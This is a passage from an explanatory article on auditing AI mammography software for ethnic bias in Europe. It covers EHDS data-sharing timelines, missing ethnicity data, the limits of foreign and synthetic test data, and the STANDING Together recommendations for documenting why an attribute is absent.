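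Most of the EHDS rules on secondary use (uses other than patient care) apply from 26 March 2029. The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin almost eight months earlier, so providers can't rely on the EHDS for their first assessments. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that 29 countries are preparing guidelines and technical specifications in the joint project TEHDAS2. Meanwhile, hospitals and auditors can still make their own agreements, which the EHDS does not override.

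### Will the EHDS contain ethnicity?

It will contain ethnicity only where somebody has recorded it. The regulation requires hospitals to share certain data they hold, but its rules on secondary use do not require them to ask patients anything new. Hospital D in the earlier example never asked about ethnicity, so it would have no ethnicity data to share.

It is also unclear whether a hospital that records ethnicity has to share it. The list of data categories does not name ethnicity, but two of the categories might cover it: data from electronic health records, and "socioeconomic, environmental and behavioural determinants of health". The rules on the second category apply only from 26 March 2031. A country can remove the doubt by adding ethnicity or country of birth to its own list.

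The EHDS could still help auditors find the data that exist. Each country must publish a catalogue describing the datasets its hospitals and registries hold. If the descriptions list demographic fields and how often staff fill them in, an auditor could use the catalogue to identify hospitals that record ethnicity, instead of writing to each one.

### Testing on British or American data

A provider that can't get ethnicity data in the EU can discover problems by testing its software on British or American images. If the software misses far more cancers in Black women than in other women in London, the provider has a reason to investigate before selling it in Paris.

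A good audit result from abroad is weaker evidence, because the gaps in chest X-ray models changed even between two American hospitals. None of the audits described earlier measured an ethnic gap for the same software both abroad and in an EU country, so there is no figure for how well foreign results apply in the EU.

British screening remains the closer comparison for a programme with two readers. The provider could check how closely the two programmes match by comparing the software's sensitivity by age, breast density and type of machine in both places. The British result by ethnicity deserves little trust if these figures differ and more if they agree, though the British categories may still leave out groups that matter locally.

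### Synthetic images

A generative model can produce as many artificial mammograms as the auditor wants, but they add no evidence about real women. Suppose the model learns what cancers look like in the minority group from 15 patients and then makes 10,000 images of such cancers. If the audited software finds 8,000 of them, the calculated confidence interval for its detection rate is 79% to 81%. That is too narrow because the evidence still comes from 15 women, and a realistic interval is closer to the 55% to 93% in the first section's example. The model also can't replace missing labels, because it has to learn from labelled images.

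The 2025 review *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* warns that synthetic images can repeat or amplify imbalances in the original data and may hide how poorly a model performs under real conditions. Synthetic images don't guarantee privacy either, because a generator can reproduce features of the images it learned from. The review describes a model trained on the faces of adolescents with rare mutations. If its developers had published its internal settings, an attacker could have tested whether a particular person was in the training data.

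*Access Denied* adds that synthetic data can lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities, and cites work in which some generators were much less reliable than others for fairness tests. Synthetic images are more useful for rehearsing an audit, since a team could use them to find errors in its evaluation program before a hospital runs it on real patient data.

### Stating that an attribute is missing

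A dataset without ethnicity is easier to use responsibly if its curator explains why the field is missing. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published the STANDING Together recommendations on this in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and the team tested drafts on datasets that included mammography. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for dataset creators and 11 are for dataset users.

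The curator should include relevant attributes where available, or provide totals if individual labels could identify or endanger someone. The documentation should explain why any attribute is missing. It should also report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and whether data are missing more often in some groups. Patients should report their own attributes wherever possible. If the curator changed any data or added synthetic data, the documentation should explain how and why.

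A curator could follow this advice with statements like these:

| What happened | What the documentation could say |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked | "Ethnicity not collected. The hospital's records have no field for it." |
| The curator deleted it | "The hospital holds ethnicity for 71% of patients. We removed it because some combinations of age and ethnicity had fewer than five patients. A separate table gives totals." |
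| A review board refused | "We asked to include ethnicity. The ethics board refused because our protocol did not plan a comparison between groups." |
| Some patients declined | "12% chose 'prefer not to say' and 5% have no entry. We don't know whether this differs between groups." |

An auditor can use these statements to decide what to do next. In the first case, the hospital has to start asking patients their ethnicity or link its records to another source. In the second, the auditor can ask the hospital to run the evaluation itself. In the third, a new protocol might succeed. "Ethnicity: not available" would be true in these three cases but would not help the auditor choose between these steps.

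The recommendations for users also cover foreign test sets. A provider should explain why its data suit the people on whom hospitals will use the software, state which at-risk groups are missing or under-represented, and describe how it plans to reduce the consequences. A provider that tests on data from England should therefore say which European minorities the test could not assess.

The recommendations are based on expert agreement, not on an experiment showing that better documentation makes software fairer. They are voluntary, although Alderman and colleagues note that funders and regulators could require them. A curator who already knows why ethnicity is missing could add one sentence to the documentation with almost no effort.
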